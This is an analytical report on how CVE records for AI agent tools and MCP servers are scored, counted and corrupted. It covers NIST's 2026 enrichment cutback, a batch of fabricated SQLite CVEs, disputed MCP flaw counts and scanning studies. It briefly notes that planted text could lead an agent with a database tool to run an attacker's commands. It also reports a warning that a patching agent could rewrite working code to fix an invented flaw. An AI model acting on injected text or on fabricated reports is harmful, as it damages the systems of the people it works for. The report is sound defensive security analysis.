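A CVE record doesn't need a score. FIRST expects the organisation that maintains a product, or somebody acting for it, to produce one, but others may also score the flaw. The CNA can include a score when it publishes the record. CISA can add one as an Authorized Data Publisher, a body allowed to add information to other organisations' records. NIST can score the flaw in the NVD, GitHub rates the advisories in its own database, and companies such as Red Hat publish ratings for the software they distribute.

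JFrog alone supplied the score in the CVE record for mcp-remote. CISA added that it knew of no exploitation, did not think attackers could automate the attack, and considered the technical impact total, but it gave no CVSS score. The NVD entry was awaiting analysis the day after publication, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514* later gives its status as "Deferred". The NVD entry labels JFrog's score "secondary", though NIST has not supplied a primary one.

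JFrog was therefore scoring its own discovery. The company sells security tools, so a critical rating is good publicity, and this rating depends on a debatable choice of scope. That isn't evidence that JFrog exaggerated, and anyone can recalculate the score from the vector it published. But no NIST analyst has checked the scope choice, which determines whether the flaw is rated high or critical.

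### NIST's cutback

NIST previously aimed to enrich every CVE record and gave every flaw its own severity score, even when the CNA had already supplied one. It ended both policies on 15 April 2026 because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST had enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but was still falling behind.

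It now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, a category that NIST defined after a 2021 executive order and that includes programs designed to run with elevated privileges

All other flaws still appear in the NVD, but with the lowest priority and no date for enrichment. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will schedule it "as resources allow".

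Under the change, NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has provided one. It re-examines a record edited after enrichment only if it knows that the edit materially affects NIST's own data. NIST moved records in the backlog, which had been building since early 2024, into a "Not Scheduled" category if they had reached the NVD before 1 March 2026. None of those flaws were in CISA's catalogue, because NIST had always handled catalogued flaws first.

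mcp-remote seems to have been part of that backlog. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) shows the NVD entry as "Deferred", with 15 April 2026 as the date of its last change.

NIST's reasoning has merit. Enriching the most dangerous records on time is better than enriching every record late, and a second score for a flaw that already has one is the easiest work to drop. However, users lose an independent check on scores from CNAs while security companies are finding, numbering and scoring flaws in other people's agent tools.

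### Which agent-tool records end up with no score

A new CVE record now stays without a CVSS score if the CNA doesn't provide one, CISA doesn't add one, and NIST neither prioritizes the flaw nor accepts a request to score it.

Flaws in agent tools are unlikely to get priority treatment. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only when there is evidence of real attacks. GitHub Copilot may well qualify as software that the federal government uses, but an MCP server written by one developer almost certainly won't. An agent with shell access arguably belongs in the critical category because of that access, but NIST wrote the definition before coding agents were in common use.

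The records most at risk are those for small MCP servers, plug-ins and young frameworks whose CNA did not supply a score. It helps when a security company assigns the number, as happened with mcp-remote. A CNA of last resort often knows little about the product and may have only the requester's description to work from. Older agent-tool records without a score are also at risk, since NIST has no schedule for clearing the backlog.

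No published study appears to measure what share of agent-tool records have no score. Counting "Deferred" entries would be a poor substitute, because the record for mcp-remote is deferred and still displays a score of 9.6. An accurate count would require checking each record for a score from any source, and then checking GitHub, which may have a rating for the same flaw that the NVD lacks.

A missing score means that nobody has rated the flaw, whereas a score of 0.0 means that somebody judged it to have no impact. A filter for scores above 7.0 removes both, so a team that uses one could miss a serious flaw in a little-known MCP server because nobody had been asked to assess it.

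Enrichment also supplies the list of affected products, which scanners need to match a flaw to installed software. Its absence matters little when the CNA's own record identifies the product precisely. JFrog's record names the npm package and the exact versions, so a scanner that works by package can match it without NIST's help. If a record gives the product as "n/a", the scanner has nothing to match.

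### Invented flaws with critical scores

At the end of July 2026, several CVE records appeared for SQLite, a small database program built into many applications. The records cited advisories in a newly created GitHub repository. On 29 July, SQLite's lead developer, Richard Hipp, reported that security analysts had been emailing about fictitious flaws and that a random sample of the records had turned up no valid ones (Hipp 2026, *Fake CVEs against SQLite*).

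JFrog published its investigation the next day in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026). JFrog tested six of the SQLite records in detail. Three had critical scores, up to 9.8, and three had high scores. Most described a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

The researchers downloaded the SQLite versions that the advisories named, compared the code with the claims, and ran each advisory's demonstration attack on a build with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks triggered one. Some were ordinary queries that returned correct results, and others were not even valid input. The code contradicted the advisories as well:

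- CVE-2026-51302 blamed a function that SQLite's developers did not add until 2025, long after the version named. The memory that the advisory described as freed was only a slot in a list, which the program reuses.
- CVE-2026-51296 cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines.
- CVE-2026-51303 credited a repair to version 3.51.3, but that version made no changes to the file in question.
- CVE-2026-51304 described a real function but gave it the wrong number of arguments. SQLite also clears the pointer straight after the step that was supposed to leave it dangling.

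JFrog then audited all 55 advisories from the same GitHub account and concluded that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug but included unverified details. Besides SQLite, the advisories covered libraw, which reads photographs from digital cameras, and ESP32-audioI2S, an audio library for small devices. None concerned an agent tool, but a false report about one could take the same route.

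The comparison with the source code is strong evidence because anyone can repeat it. JFrog's other arguments are weaker. It ran the advisories through GPTZero, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text, but such detectors make mistakes, and people now also use AI to write up real flaws. It also noted that SQLite's security page did not list the flaws, but the page would also omit a real flaw that the developers had not yet heard about.

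MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July. That was quick by the standards of the CVE list, but the records had already spread. Red Hat first gave CVE-2026-51302, which described a flaw that did not exist, a score of 10.0. By the next day it had reduced the score to 7.6, which is still high.

CVSS is little help in such a case. Version 3.1 has an optional metric, report confidence, for doubt about whether a flaw is real. Its lowest value, "unknown", multiplies the score by 0.92, so the invented 9.8 would become 9.1, which is still critical.

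### How they got through

MITRE had numbered the flaws in its role as a CNA. According to Berger, MITRE's public form doesn't properly verify who is submitting a report, and the submitter can propose a severity score along with the description.

In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026), Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains why nobody caught the problem at that point. Coopersmith writes that MITRE and most other CNAs that number flaws in other people's code work on an "honor system". They trust the requester to have checked the facts, because they often lack the money, software or technical details to check for themselves.

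SQLite's developers were the obvious people to ask, but Hipp says that MITRE never contacted them. Contributors to Hipp's thread disagreed about how much blame MITRE deserved. One compared it to a librarian who files what others have written. Another replied that MITRE had assigned these numbers itself and was therefore responsible for the records' accuracy, like any other CNA. The reply is more convincing because MITRE also had the power to reject the records and used it after outsiders complained.

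Later stages added detail without testing the claims. Berger says that the NVD flagged the flaws as critical and that CISA agreed. SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline* describes them as NVD entries with enrichment from CISA. That account fits NIST's new policy better, since the NVD also displays scores from other sources. Either way, an analyst can choose CVSS values from a plausible description without looking at the code.

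Berger says NIST's reduced role since 2024 has removed a safety net, but this probably overstates the protection the old system gave. NIST describes enrichment as adding details such as scores and product lists, and doesn't mention reproducing flaws. An experienced analyst might have noticed something odd, but the process didn't require anyone to run the demonstration attack.

Some of these fakes would have failed much simpler tests. For open-source software, a program can check whether a cited function exists in the named version and whether a file has as many lines as the advisory implies. The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the records through Claude, which flagged them as fabricated. Automated checks like these could stop the crudest fakes with little effort, though they would not catch a careful forger and are no use for closed-source products. Fully reproducing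 every flaw would be much slower and would lengthen the existing delays in assigning CVE numbers.

curl, by contrast, was receiving very few invented flaws by then. The difference may be that a report to curl goes to people who know the code, while a request to MITRE doesn't have to. Projects can get the same protection by becoming CNAs. When somebody suggested this to Hipp, he looked at the requirements and answered, "Yikes, that's a lot of process."

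It isn't clear who was behind the batch or why. SQLite's developers say on their website that some hackers are rewarded for the number and severity of the CVEs they write, but nobody has shown that this was the motive here. The developers also say that past SQLite flaws required an attacker to submit either database commands or a malicious database file, which few applications allow. An agent with a database tool may be an exception, because planted text could get the model to submit an attacker's commands. A genuine SQLite flaw could therefore matter more to people who run agents than to most other users.

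Even if all 54 invented flaws had become published CVE records, they would make up less than 0.1% of the about 67,000 published in 2026 by 18 September. That share does not show how many false records exist overall, because SQLite has attentive developers and many expert users, whereas an invented flaw in an obscure MCP server might go unchallenged.

False records also affect how people treat real ones. Hipp advised readers to assume that new CVEs against SQLite were probably fake, which was sensible that week but would be dangerous as a habit. Truesec, a security company, suggests that CVE records and CVSS scores may be less reliable for deciding what to patch first until somebody finds a way to handle the flood of AI-written reports. Berger warns that when companies let agents handle their patching, an agent that encounters an invented CVE may look for a function that doesn't exist and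 then change working code to fix the supposed flaw.

### Several flaws in one record

A record can also be misleading if it combines several real flaws. On 5 August 2026 the CVE Board discussed a CNA that was putting several vulnerabilities into single records, according to the CVE Program's minutes. The CNA cited rising numbers and efficiency. Board members worried that the practice would disrupt security tools that need to identify each flaw separately, and generally agreed that the programme should reinforce its rule of one record per vulnerability.

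Bundling several flaws into one record also makes severity scores harder to interpret. If a record covers both a harmless crash and a way to run commands, a single score cannot describe both. A user who has fixed only one of them has no simple way to record that. The Board planned to first add a note to the affected records, then find out how common bundling is and why it happens.

When several researchers point similar AI tools at the same code, they may report the same flaw to different CNAs and create duplicate CVE records. According to CVE Program minutes, the Board asked a small group on 19 August to review how CNAs should handle duplicates, scope and credit in AI-assisted research. Duplicates and invented flaws raise the number of CVE records, while bundling lowers it, so the errors do not all bias the count in the same direction.

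### CISA's quality framework

*CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*, which CISA published on 22 September 2026, argues that the programme must move from growth to a focus on reliability, responsiveness and data quality. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, describes four areas the framework covers and some possible ways to measure them.

| Area | Possible measures |
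|---|---|
| Governance | How quickly the programme makes decisions, and how it identifies and resolves conflicts of interest |
| Participation | The number and diversity of active CNAs |
| Infrastructure | How reliably the programme's systems run and respond |
| Content of records | The share that meet quality criteria, and how often they need correction after publication |

The framework sets no targets or deadlines for any of these. It would not by itself have stopped the SQLite batch, because it does not require a CNA to contact the developers or check a claim against the code. A measure of later corrections might have reflected the episode, but only after companies had spent time on it.

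Quality criteria that check only whether the fields are filled in could reward a good forgery, because an invented record can have a description, a version number, a weakness type and a critical score. A separate draft inside the CVE Program, by the CVE Consumer Working Group's *CVE DQAF* project, goes further by distinguishing a weakness type that is missing from one that is too vague to use and one that is wrong. Software can easily find the missing ones, but finding the wrong ones requires someone who understands the flaw.

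CISA's plans could do more about missing scores. In its earlier quality plan, from September 2025, CISA promised to extend its enrichment work and let more organisations add data to CVE records. That could fill some of the gap NIST has left, including for small agent tools outside the priority groups. But the new contributors would need to examine the flaws themselves, because in the SQLite case enrichment made invented flaws look more official.

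## How many flaws have been published in agent tools

No organisation keeps an official count of flaws in agent tools. CVE records and GitHub advisories have no field that marks a product as an agent tool, so anyone counting them has to choose search terms and decide which products qualify. The published totals therefore differ a lot, and some are wrong.

### MCP flaws in 2025: zero, 17, 95 or 99

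Arve Kjoelen, former head of information security at McAfee, counted 99 MCP-related CVE records published in 2025, according to *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a post from the security company Helmet. Dumbris's *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup* instead reports no MCP CVEs in 2024 or 2025 and nine in the first three months of 2026.

Dumbris's count of zero for 2025 is a mistake. It would be defensible if the count covered only flaws in the protocol itself, but all nine of the 2026 flaws are in products, such as Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, and one is in a development tool, MCPJam Inspector. By that standard, the 2025 total has to include CVE-2025-49596 in the MCP project's own Inspector and CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote, which were both public by July 2025.

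The list's count of nine flaws for early 2026 is also too low. He and colleagues name five flaws with 2026 numbers that the list omits, including one in MCP's TypeScript SDK. Two of the nine have identifiers that end in an asterisk, so a reader cannot look them up.

Kjoelen's figure has better support. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, written for TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVE records. They used keywords to find possible AI flaws and a language model to check the matches. They found 95 flaws in MCP servers in 2025 and none in 2024. Their total for 2018 to 2025 is 102, which would put the other seven between 2018 and 2023, before MCP existed. MCP also has other meanings, for example in chip packaging and Linux drivers, so a few unrelated records were probably counted, and some of the 95 may be wrong for the same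 reason.

He and colleagues were much stricter. Of their 24 MCP flaws, only 17 date from 2025. They reached the 24 in four steps:

1. A search for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" returned 119 records, of which 108 were left after they removed duplicates and records marked as reserved or rejected.
2. In 72 of the 108, MCP meant something else, which left 36.
3. Another eight mentioned the protocol only in passing.
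4. Four more were incomplete or unconfirmed.

Strict criteria explain only a little of the gap between 17 and 95, because only 36 of the records concerned the AI protocol at all. The search seems to have missed many flaws that TrendAI found. The data also cannot be used for monthly counts, because many of the records give only a year and the researchers' software turns a bare "2025" into 1 January 2025. As a result, 14 of the 17 appear to come from January 2025.

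The best available figure for 2025 is therefore a little under 100, for a broad definition of an MCP flaw.

### "30 in 60 days" and "more than 40"

*MCP Security 2026*, a guide published in March 2026, reports that researchers filed more than 30 CVEs against MCP servers, clients and infrastructure in January and February. It cites the NVD and GitHub's advisories but does not list the flaws, so readers cannot check the total.

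The guide's breakdown by type also suggests that some of the 30 may be older incidents or may have no CVE. Its "other" group includes leaks between customers, supply chain attacks and bypassed trust checks, but the guide's examples of all three date from 2025. One of them, the Asana bug, seems never to have had a CVE number.

He and colleagues counted only seven flaws in the same two months. The figure of 30 is still not absurd, because TrendAI's count for 2025 was more than five times theirs, and the same ratio would turn seven into about 39.

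AgentLair (2026) raised the total to more than 40 for January to April. Its timeline repeats the earlier count of 30 and adds the ten CVEs that OX Security announced in April, which would explain the new total. That sum is unreliable because OX's ten products had only nine distinct identifiers. One of them, CVE-2025-65720, also has a 2025 number, although the flaw may have become public in 2026.

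Nearly a hundred CVEs in agent tools were published in 2025 alone. A Patch Day Alert headline refers to fifty CVEs in eighteen months, which is too low. The fifty come from the Vulnerable MCP Project, which catalogues vulnerabilities whether or not they have a CVE number.

These counts are rough, but 95 flaws in 2025 works out to about eight a month. The early counts for 2026 work out to 15 a month (30 in two months) and ten a month (40 in four months). Girnus and colleagues forecast 180 to 280 MCP flaws for 2026, or 15 to 23 a month. The early counts are too loosely defined to show whether the year is on course for that.

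### Series that cover more than MCP

MCP servers are only one kind of agent tool. TrendAI also has a category for agentic AI and a larger one for tools and applications built on language models.

*The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap*, by Reco, a company that sells AI security, uses the NVD to track 637 CVEs in agents and language-model tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, reports that 525 of them became public in the 18 months from January 2025. That is about 29 a month, compared with fewer than five a month in 2023 and 2024.

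The table puts these beside Safety's figures for Python packages.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | CVEs in MCP servers | 0 in 2024 | 95 in 2025 |
| Girnus and colleagues | CVEs in agentic AI | 74 in 2024 | 263 in 2025 |
| Girnus and colleagues | CVEs in language-model tools and applications | 419 in 2024 | 756 in 2025 |
| Reco | CVEs in agents and language-model tools | Under 5 a month in 2023–24 | About 29 a month, January 2025 to mid-2026 |
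| Costa | GitHub advisories for AI tools on PyPI, without PraisonAI | 16 in January 2026 | 47 in June 2026 |

Every published count rises over time, but no two can be combined. TrendAI counted 419 flaws in language-model tools for 2024 alone, while Reco counted only 112 for 2023 and 2024 together. TrendAI's categories also overlap, so adding their totals would count some flaws twice.

The growth rate depends heavily on the category chosen, and new, narrow categories show the most dramatic increases. MCP flaws rose from zero to 95. Agentic AI flaws rose to three and a half times their 2024 level, while flaws in language-model tools rose by 80%. TrendAI's total for all AI grew by only 35%, partly because about half of that total concerns graphics chips and their drivers, which are much older products.

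One project can also account for much of a total. OpenClaw published 602 advisories in the fifteen weeks to 15 May 2026, more than the 525 CVEs that Reco tracked in 18 months across all the tools it covered.

The latest broad total comes from the security company Expel, which in August 2026 was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors. This is a running total without dates, so it doesn't show how the count has changed over time. Ten products account for about 770 of the flaws, led by n8n with 161, Langflow with 121 and OpenClaw with 102. n8n and Langflow let users build automated workflows by connecting blocks on a screen.

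Expel lists 82 CVEs for LangChain in a table but 55 in the text. Its figure for OpenClaw is well below the 238 that one blog had already reported in the spring. One of the three flaws it lists under LiteLLM is in Trivy, a separate security scanner. Expel's figures are good enough to show that there are well over a thousand CVEs in AI software, but not to compare products closely.

No published monthly count of flaws in agent tools seems to continue into autumn 2026. Safety's ends in June, and Reco's 18-month average appears to end at about the same time. Since then there are only individual disclosures. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an audit by the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, and IBM announced new critical flaws in Langflow on 28 October. These disclosures show that researchers were still finding flaws, but not whether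 the monthly rate had risen or fallen since June.

### 295 advisories on GitHub

Shifat and colleagues show how much a keyword search can distort a count. They searched GitHub's advisories for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 matches affecting 133 packages. They then read each package's documentation to judge whether the package would still have a purpose without a language model.

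| Group | Packages | Advisories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses its purpose without a language model | 84 | 226 | vLLM, Ollama, LangChain, LiteLLM |
| Works without one but often supports such systems | 16 | 34 | Keras, Milvus, Weaviate, n8n |
| Has little or nothing to do with language models | 33 | 35 | Wasmtime, Directus |

A quarter of the packages were irrelevant, though they had only 12% of the advisories. Whether to count the middle group is a matter of judgement. It includes n8n, which was ordinary automation software before people built agents with it and still works as such. n8n has more CVEs than any other product in Expel's top ten, so the choice affects the count. Even the first group includes software that isn't agent tooling, such as vLLM and Ollama, which only run models.

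About 65% of the advisories were rated high or critical. Besides injection and deserialisation flaws, they included 19 labels for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, and 37 for ways of exhausting a program's memory or processing time. CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, was not among the ten most common.

GitHub's format has no field for whether a language model takes part in an attack, so the researchers had to read advisories to find out. In the sample of 100 that they sorted using OWASP's list of risks:

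- Supply chain problems, meaning weaknesses in components that other systems rely on, appeared in 44.
- Excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than it should, appeared in 20.
- Seven of the 18 with prompt injection also involved both excessive agency and careless handling of the model's output.

An extra field for model involvement would make these cases much easier to count, but people would not always fill it in the same way. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good for this kind of work, but it would still leave a fair number of advisories in the wrong group.

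### AI tools on PyPI in early 2026

The clearest evidence of recent growth comes from Safety's study of the 1,352 Python advisories from January to June 2026, in which Costa found that AI tools' share of the monthly total rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. Costa also found that 71% of the flaws in AI tools were rated high or critical, compared with 45% of other flaws.

PraisonAI accounts for a large part of this, with 120 advisories, 83% of them rated high or critical. Many of the advisories trace an attacker's input through the code line by line in a similar format, so Costa concluded that somebody had audited the project systematically.

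Without PraisonAI, advisories for AI tools still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June. The June advisories came from 20 projects, so the increase was clearly not the work of one auditor. If 71% of all 347 AI advisories and 83% of PraisonAI's were rated high or critical in severity, about 65% of the other 227 were too, still 20 points above the rest of PyPI.

The doubling in share is less robust. In June, PraisonAI had at least 38 advisories and other AI projects had 47, for a total of at least 85. If 85 was 34% of all advisories that month, there were about 250. Without PraisonAI's 38, AI tools had 47 out of 212, or about 22%, and any further PraisonAI advisories in June would make that share lower still. On these figures, other AI tools rose from about 16% of the total to 22% at most. Much of the threefold rise in their number matched a general increase, since monthly CVE disclosures for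 all software doubled in 2026, as Markovic reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

A surge in records could also be a surge in bad records, such as those for the invented SQLite flaws. Costa checked for this in 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most advisories. Of these, 96% listed a fixed version. Only five had no fixed version, no link to a fix and no notice from the maker, and all five turned out to be legitimate. Costa did not reproduce the flaws, but a wholly invented batch would probably have failed this check, because the maintainers had responded to nearly every report.

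### The types of weakness differ between tools

Nearly all these flaws belong to types that programmers have known for decades, but the mix depends on what the software does.

| Flaws counted | Most common weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Kjoelen's 99 MCP CVEs | Command injection, about 60% |
| The 24 MCP CVEs of He and colleagues | Command injection 7, path traversal 5, remote code execution 4 |
| Safety's 347 advisories for AI tools | Path traversal 12%, missing authorisation 12%, access to other users' objects 9%, request forgery 9% |

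Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around command-line programs, so command injection is the natural mistake. `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's official server for the version-control program Git, had a tool called `git_diff` that compares versions of a file. According to He et al., the tool passed its arguments to Git without checking them. Git treats text that starts with dashes as an option, so an attacker could enter `--output` where the tool expected the name of a version and change what the command did. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025. The same server had two other critical flaws, so this one small program accounts for an eighth of the researchers' data.

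MCP clients and SDKs have a different mix of flaws. One flaw in the TypeScript SDK allowed DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a malicious web page send requests to a program on the visitor's own computer. A user only had to open such a page for it to send commands to a local MCP server.

The AI tools in Safety's data are often web applications with many users, so their flaws tend to be in how they control what each user can do. A typical example is CVE-2026-55255 in Langflow. According to Expel, Langflow checked that a user had logged in but not that they owned the workflow they asked to run, so anyone with an account could run someone else's workflow if they knew its identifier. Another common type of flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an attacker make a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly.

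The late-October flaws in Langflow show the same basic errors. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a login feature, on by default, that gave full administrator access to anyone who requested it. An earlier fix had shortened how long that access lasted but left the feature open. A second critical flaw let people run code without an account.

Percentages from different datasets should be compared carefully because some labels describe a mistake, such as command injection, and others describe its result, such as remote code execution. He and colleagues use these two labels as separate categories, so another analyst could classify some of their four remote code execution flaws as command injection given the same facts.

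### A sweep of 19,000 MCP repositories

A scan looks for flaws directly, including in software that nobody has examined. TrendAI's researchers ran the largest scan of MCP servers described here, covering more than 19,000 code repositories on GitHub. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, describe how they narrowed down the results:

| Step | Suspected flaws left |
|---|---|
| An agent using Google's Gemini looks for every possible flaw | 17,558 |
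| The same model, with a new prompt, removes obvious inventions | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the sample | 438 |
| People check what is left | 93 |

Of the 438 findings that remained after three rounds of AI review, nearly four in five were not exploitable flaws by the researchers' standards. The largest group, 56%, made no sense in context. For example, the agent reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database that the server already let its users change. Another 17% were about missing authentication, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore because most MCP servers lack it. About 5% were real weaknesses that an attacker would be very unlikely to use.

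The fake SQLite reports described invented functions, but here the agent had often read the code correctly and was wrong about which boundary the server was supposed to enforce. People also disagree about which boundaries a server should enforce, as the dispute over STDIO showed. Oliveira and Fiser also warn against dismissing all of these findings. Some involved running code on a local server, which could matter if an attacker took over the service that supplies the model and used it to send malicious tool calls.

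Of the 93 confirmed flaws, 26% were SQL injection, about 22% allowed remote code execution, and 19% were path traversal. These figures don't measure how common missing authentication is, because the researchers excluded it from the start.

Oliveira and Fiser then estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable flaws, with a central figure of about 770. To get 770, they divide 93 by 2,287, which gives 4.1%, and apply that rate to 19,000 repositories. The problem is that the 2,287 were suspected flaws, not repositories. The rate should apply to the 15,000 suspected flaws from which the sample came:

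0.041 × 15,000 ≈ 610 exploitable flaws

Sampling error alone gives a range of about 490 to 730 flaws. Fewer repositories must be affected, because one repository can have several flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, which suggests at most about 450 affected repositories in total, or just over 2%.

The true number could still be higher. Nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the Claude agent rejected, and Oliveira and Fiser allow that it may have missed up to 40% of the real flaws, which would raise the count from 610 to about 1,000. The first agent may also have missed some flaws, which no later step could recover.

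### Why scans find more than the records show

Even 610 flaws would be more than six times the 95 MCP flaws that received CVE numbers in 2025. One reason for the gap is that many of the scanned repositories are probably small personal projects that no researcher has examined. The gap is far wider in software generally. Anthropic's scanning programme had reported 37,966 findings by November 2026, but VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to the company in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

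Scan results also differ. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) tested 273 open-source MCP servers and verified bugs in 118 (43%), about 20 times the share implied by TrendAI's results. The gap is largely due to differences in method.

ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that runs software with a stream of hostile inputs and records the results. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, so they miss a file tool that returns somebody's private key without crashing. ToFu therefore uses a tool's description to determine what each argument should be. If the description limits an argument to files inside the project folder, ToFu tries paths outside it and records which files the tool opens. A language model helps match the descriptions to tests, but it does not judge the results.

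This approach can prove that a tool does not behave as promised, which reading the code often cannot do. It also counts more things as bugs, because Ananto and colleagues assume that an attacker can choose any argument, and they include minor problems such as false log entries. TrendAI's reviewers rejected findings that required the attacker to already have access to the server. A local file tool that accepts any path could therefore count as flawed in one study but not in the other.

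The two studies also use different units. ToFu found 253 bugs affecting 343 tools, presumably because some tools share faulty code. Under the CVE counting rules, a bug in shared code would normally get one number, so 253 is the better figure to compare with CVE totals. It is more than two and a half times the number of MCP CVEs for 2025, and the bugs come from fewer than 300 servers.

Some widely repeated scan results count servers with risky features, whether or not those servers have flaws. Endor Labs' *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* reports that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations use file operations prone to path traversal. That 82% would include a server that opens files and checks every path properly. *MCP Security 2026* misreports the figure as the share whose file operations "are vulnerable to path traversal attacks". Reco's finding that half of 500 MCP servers can run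 shell commands is also a count of features. It helps estimate how much damage an attack might cause, but running commands may be what the server is for.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers in an MCP registry, deals sensibly with false positives. Its researchers labelled 414 of their scanner's findings by hand, worked out how often each type of warning was right, and reduced their estimates accordingly. If a scanner flags 100 servers for command injection and a manual check shows that 60% of such warnings are right, the corrected estimate is 60 servers. The method does not correct for flaws that the scanner misses, so its results can still be too low.

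### What a rate per package needs

A rising number of flaws says little about a typical package unless one also knows how many packages there are. Several denominators are available for MCP servers, and they give very different answers for the same 95 CVEs:

| Denominator | Servers | CVEs per 100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Official registry, February 2026, as reported by *MCP Security 2026* | 518 | 18 |
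| Active public servers, as Anthropic reported in December 2025 | More than 10,000 | Under 1 |
| Repositories in TrendAI's sweep | 19,077 | 0.5 |

None of these figures is the share of servers with a flaw. To calculate that, a researcher would have to count each affected server once, even one like `mcp-server-git` that has three CVEs. The affected servers and the total would also have to come from the same list. Dividing all MCP flaws by the size of the official registry is wrong if many of the flaws are in servers outside it.

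Calculating a rate also requires someone to have examined every server on the list, or a random sample of them. A server without a CVE may be safe, or it may not have been examined. ToFu's 118 out of 273 meets this condition because the researchers tested all 273 servers. The rate applies to other MCP servers only if those 273 are typical.

The list also has to stay the same during measurement. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. A scan from March may therefore describe different software from what a user reaches under that name in September. A reliable rate needs a date and, where possible, a version number for each server.

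Severity figures can go wrong in the same way. He and colleagues rate 87.5% of their MCP flaws as high or critical, while Girnus and colleagues give 38.2% in the TrendAI report. The difference is probably partly because TrendAI's total includes records without a CVSS score. Of all the AI flaws TrendAI found, 1,593 were high or critical, which is 26% of all 6,086 records but 49% of the 3,257 that had a score. The report confuses these two percentages at one point.

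## Why the counts rise

The number of published flaws in agent tools depends on several things besides how many mistakes developers make. Writing the monthly count as a product helps to keep them apart:

monthly count = *P* × *e* × *f* × *d* × *n*

Here *P* is the number of packages in use, *e* is the share of them examined that month, and *f* is the average number of new flaws found in each examined package. *d* is the share of those flaws that are published, and *n* is the share of published flaws to which a CNA assigns a number. The figures in this example are invented.

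| Factor | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages in use (*P*) | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Share examined (*e*) | 5% | 15% | × 3 |
| Flaws found per examined package (*f*) | 2 | 2 | none |
| Share published (*d*) | 80% | 80% | none |
| Share numbered (*n*) | 50% | 80% | × 1.6 |
| New CVE records in the month | 40 | 384 | × 9.6 |

The count grows 9.6-fold with no change in flaws per package. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the growth between them using logarithms, which attributes about half of it to the extra searching, just under a third to the new packages, and about a fifth to the numbering.

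The factor *f* depends on the searcher as well as the code. If every package contains ten flaws and a reviewer finds two, a better tool that finds six will triple the count even though the software is no worse. The factors also affect each other, since researchers start with popular packages and finding one serious flaw leads people to look for more. Backfill, which numbers flaws that were already public in earlier months, has to be added to the product separately.

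### Totals for all software

Flaws in agent tools are a small part of the CVE list, which is growing very fast. In February 2026 FIRST, which owns CVSS, forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). It added that 70,000 to 100,000 was "entirely possible" (Computer Weekly, 2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000.

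The real total passed that figure in September. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for the year on 13 November, while the tracker CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU's figure for the whole of 2025 is 48,150. The full CVE list reached its 100,000th entry only in 2018. Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018), written for that occasion, already called CVE counts "problematic" as data.

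The pace picked up during the year:

| Period in 2026 | New CVEs | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | 20,293 | About 5,100 |
| May to August | About 37,600 | About 9,400 |
| September to 14 November | About 39,800 | About 16,000 |

The April total comes from Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), the August total from the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, and the November total from CVE.ICU. Counts can vary by source. For example, Google's researchers counted 5,045 CVEs in January, according to Greig (2026), while Gamblin counted 4,283. But differences of that size are much too small to explain the acceleration. If the autumn pace continues, the 2026 total will exceed 120,000, outside FIRST's 90% range.

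The June update made the February forecast look worse than it was. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that disclosures were running 46.3% above the earlier projection, with 6,420 more CVEs by April than expected. Both numbers also appear in Gamblin's analysis, which gives the February forecast as 43,757 instead of the published 59,427. If the published forecast is spread over the year in the same monthly pattern as Gamblin's, it implies about 18,800 CVEs by the end of April, and the actual total was only 8% higher than that.

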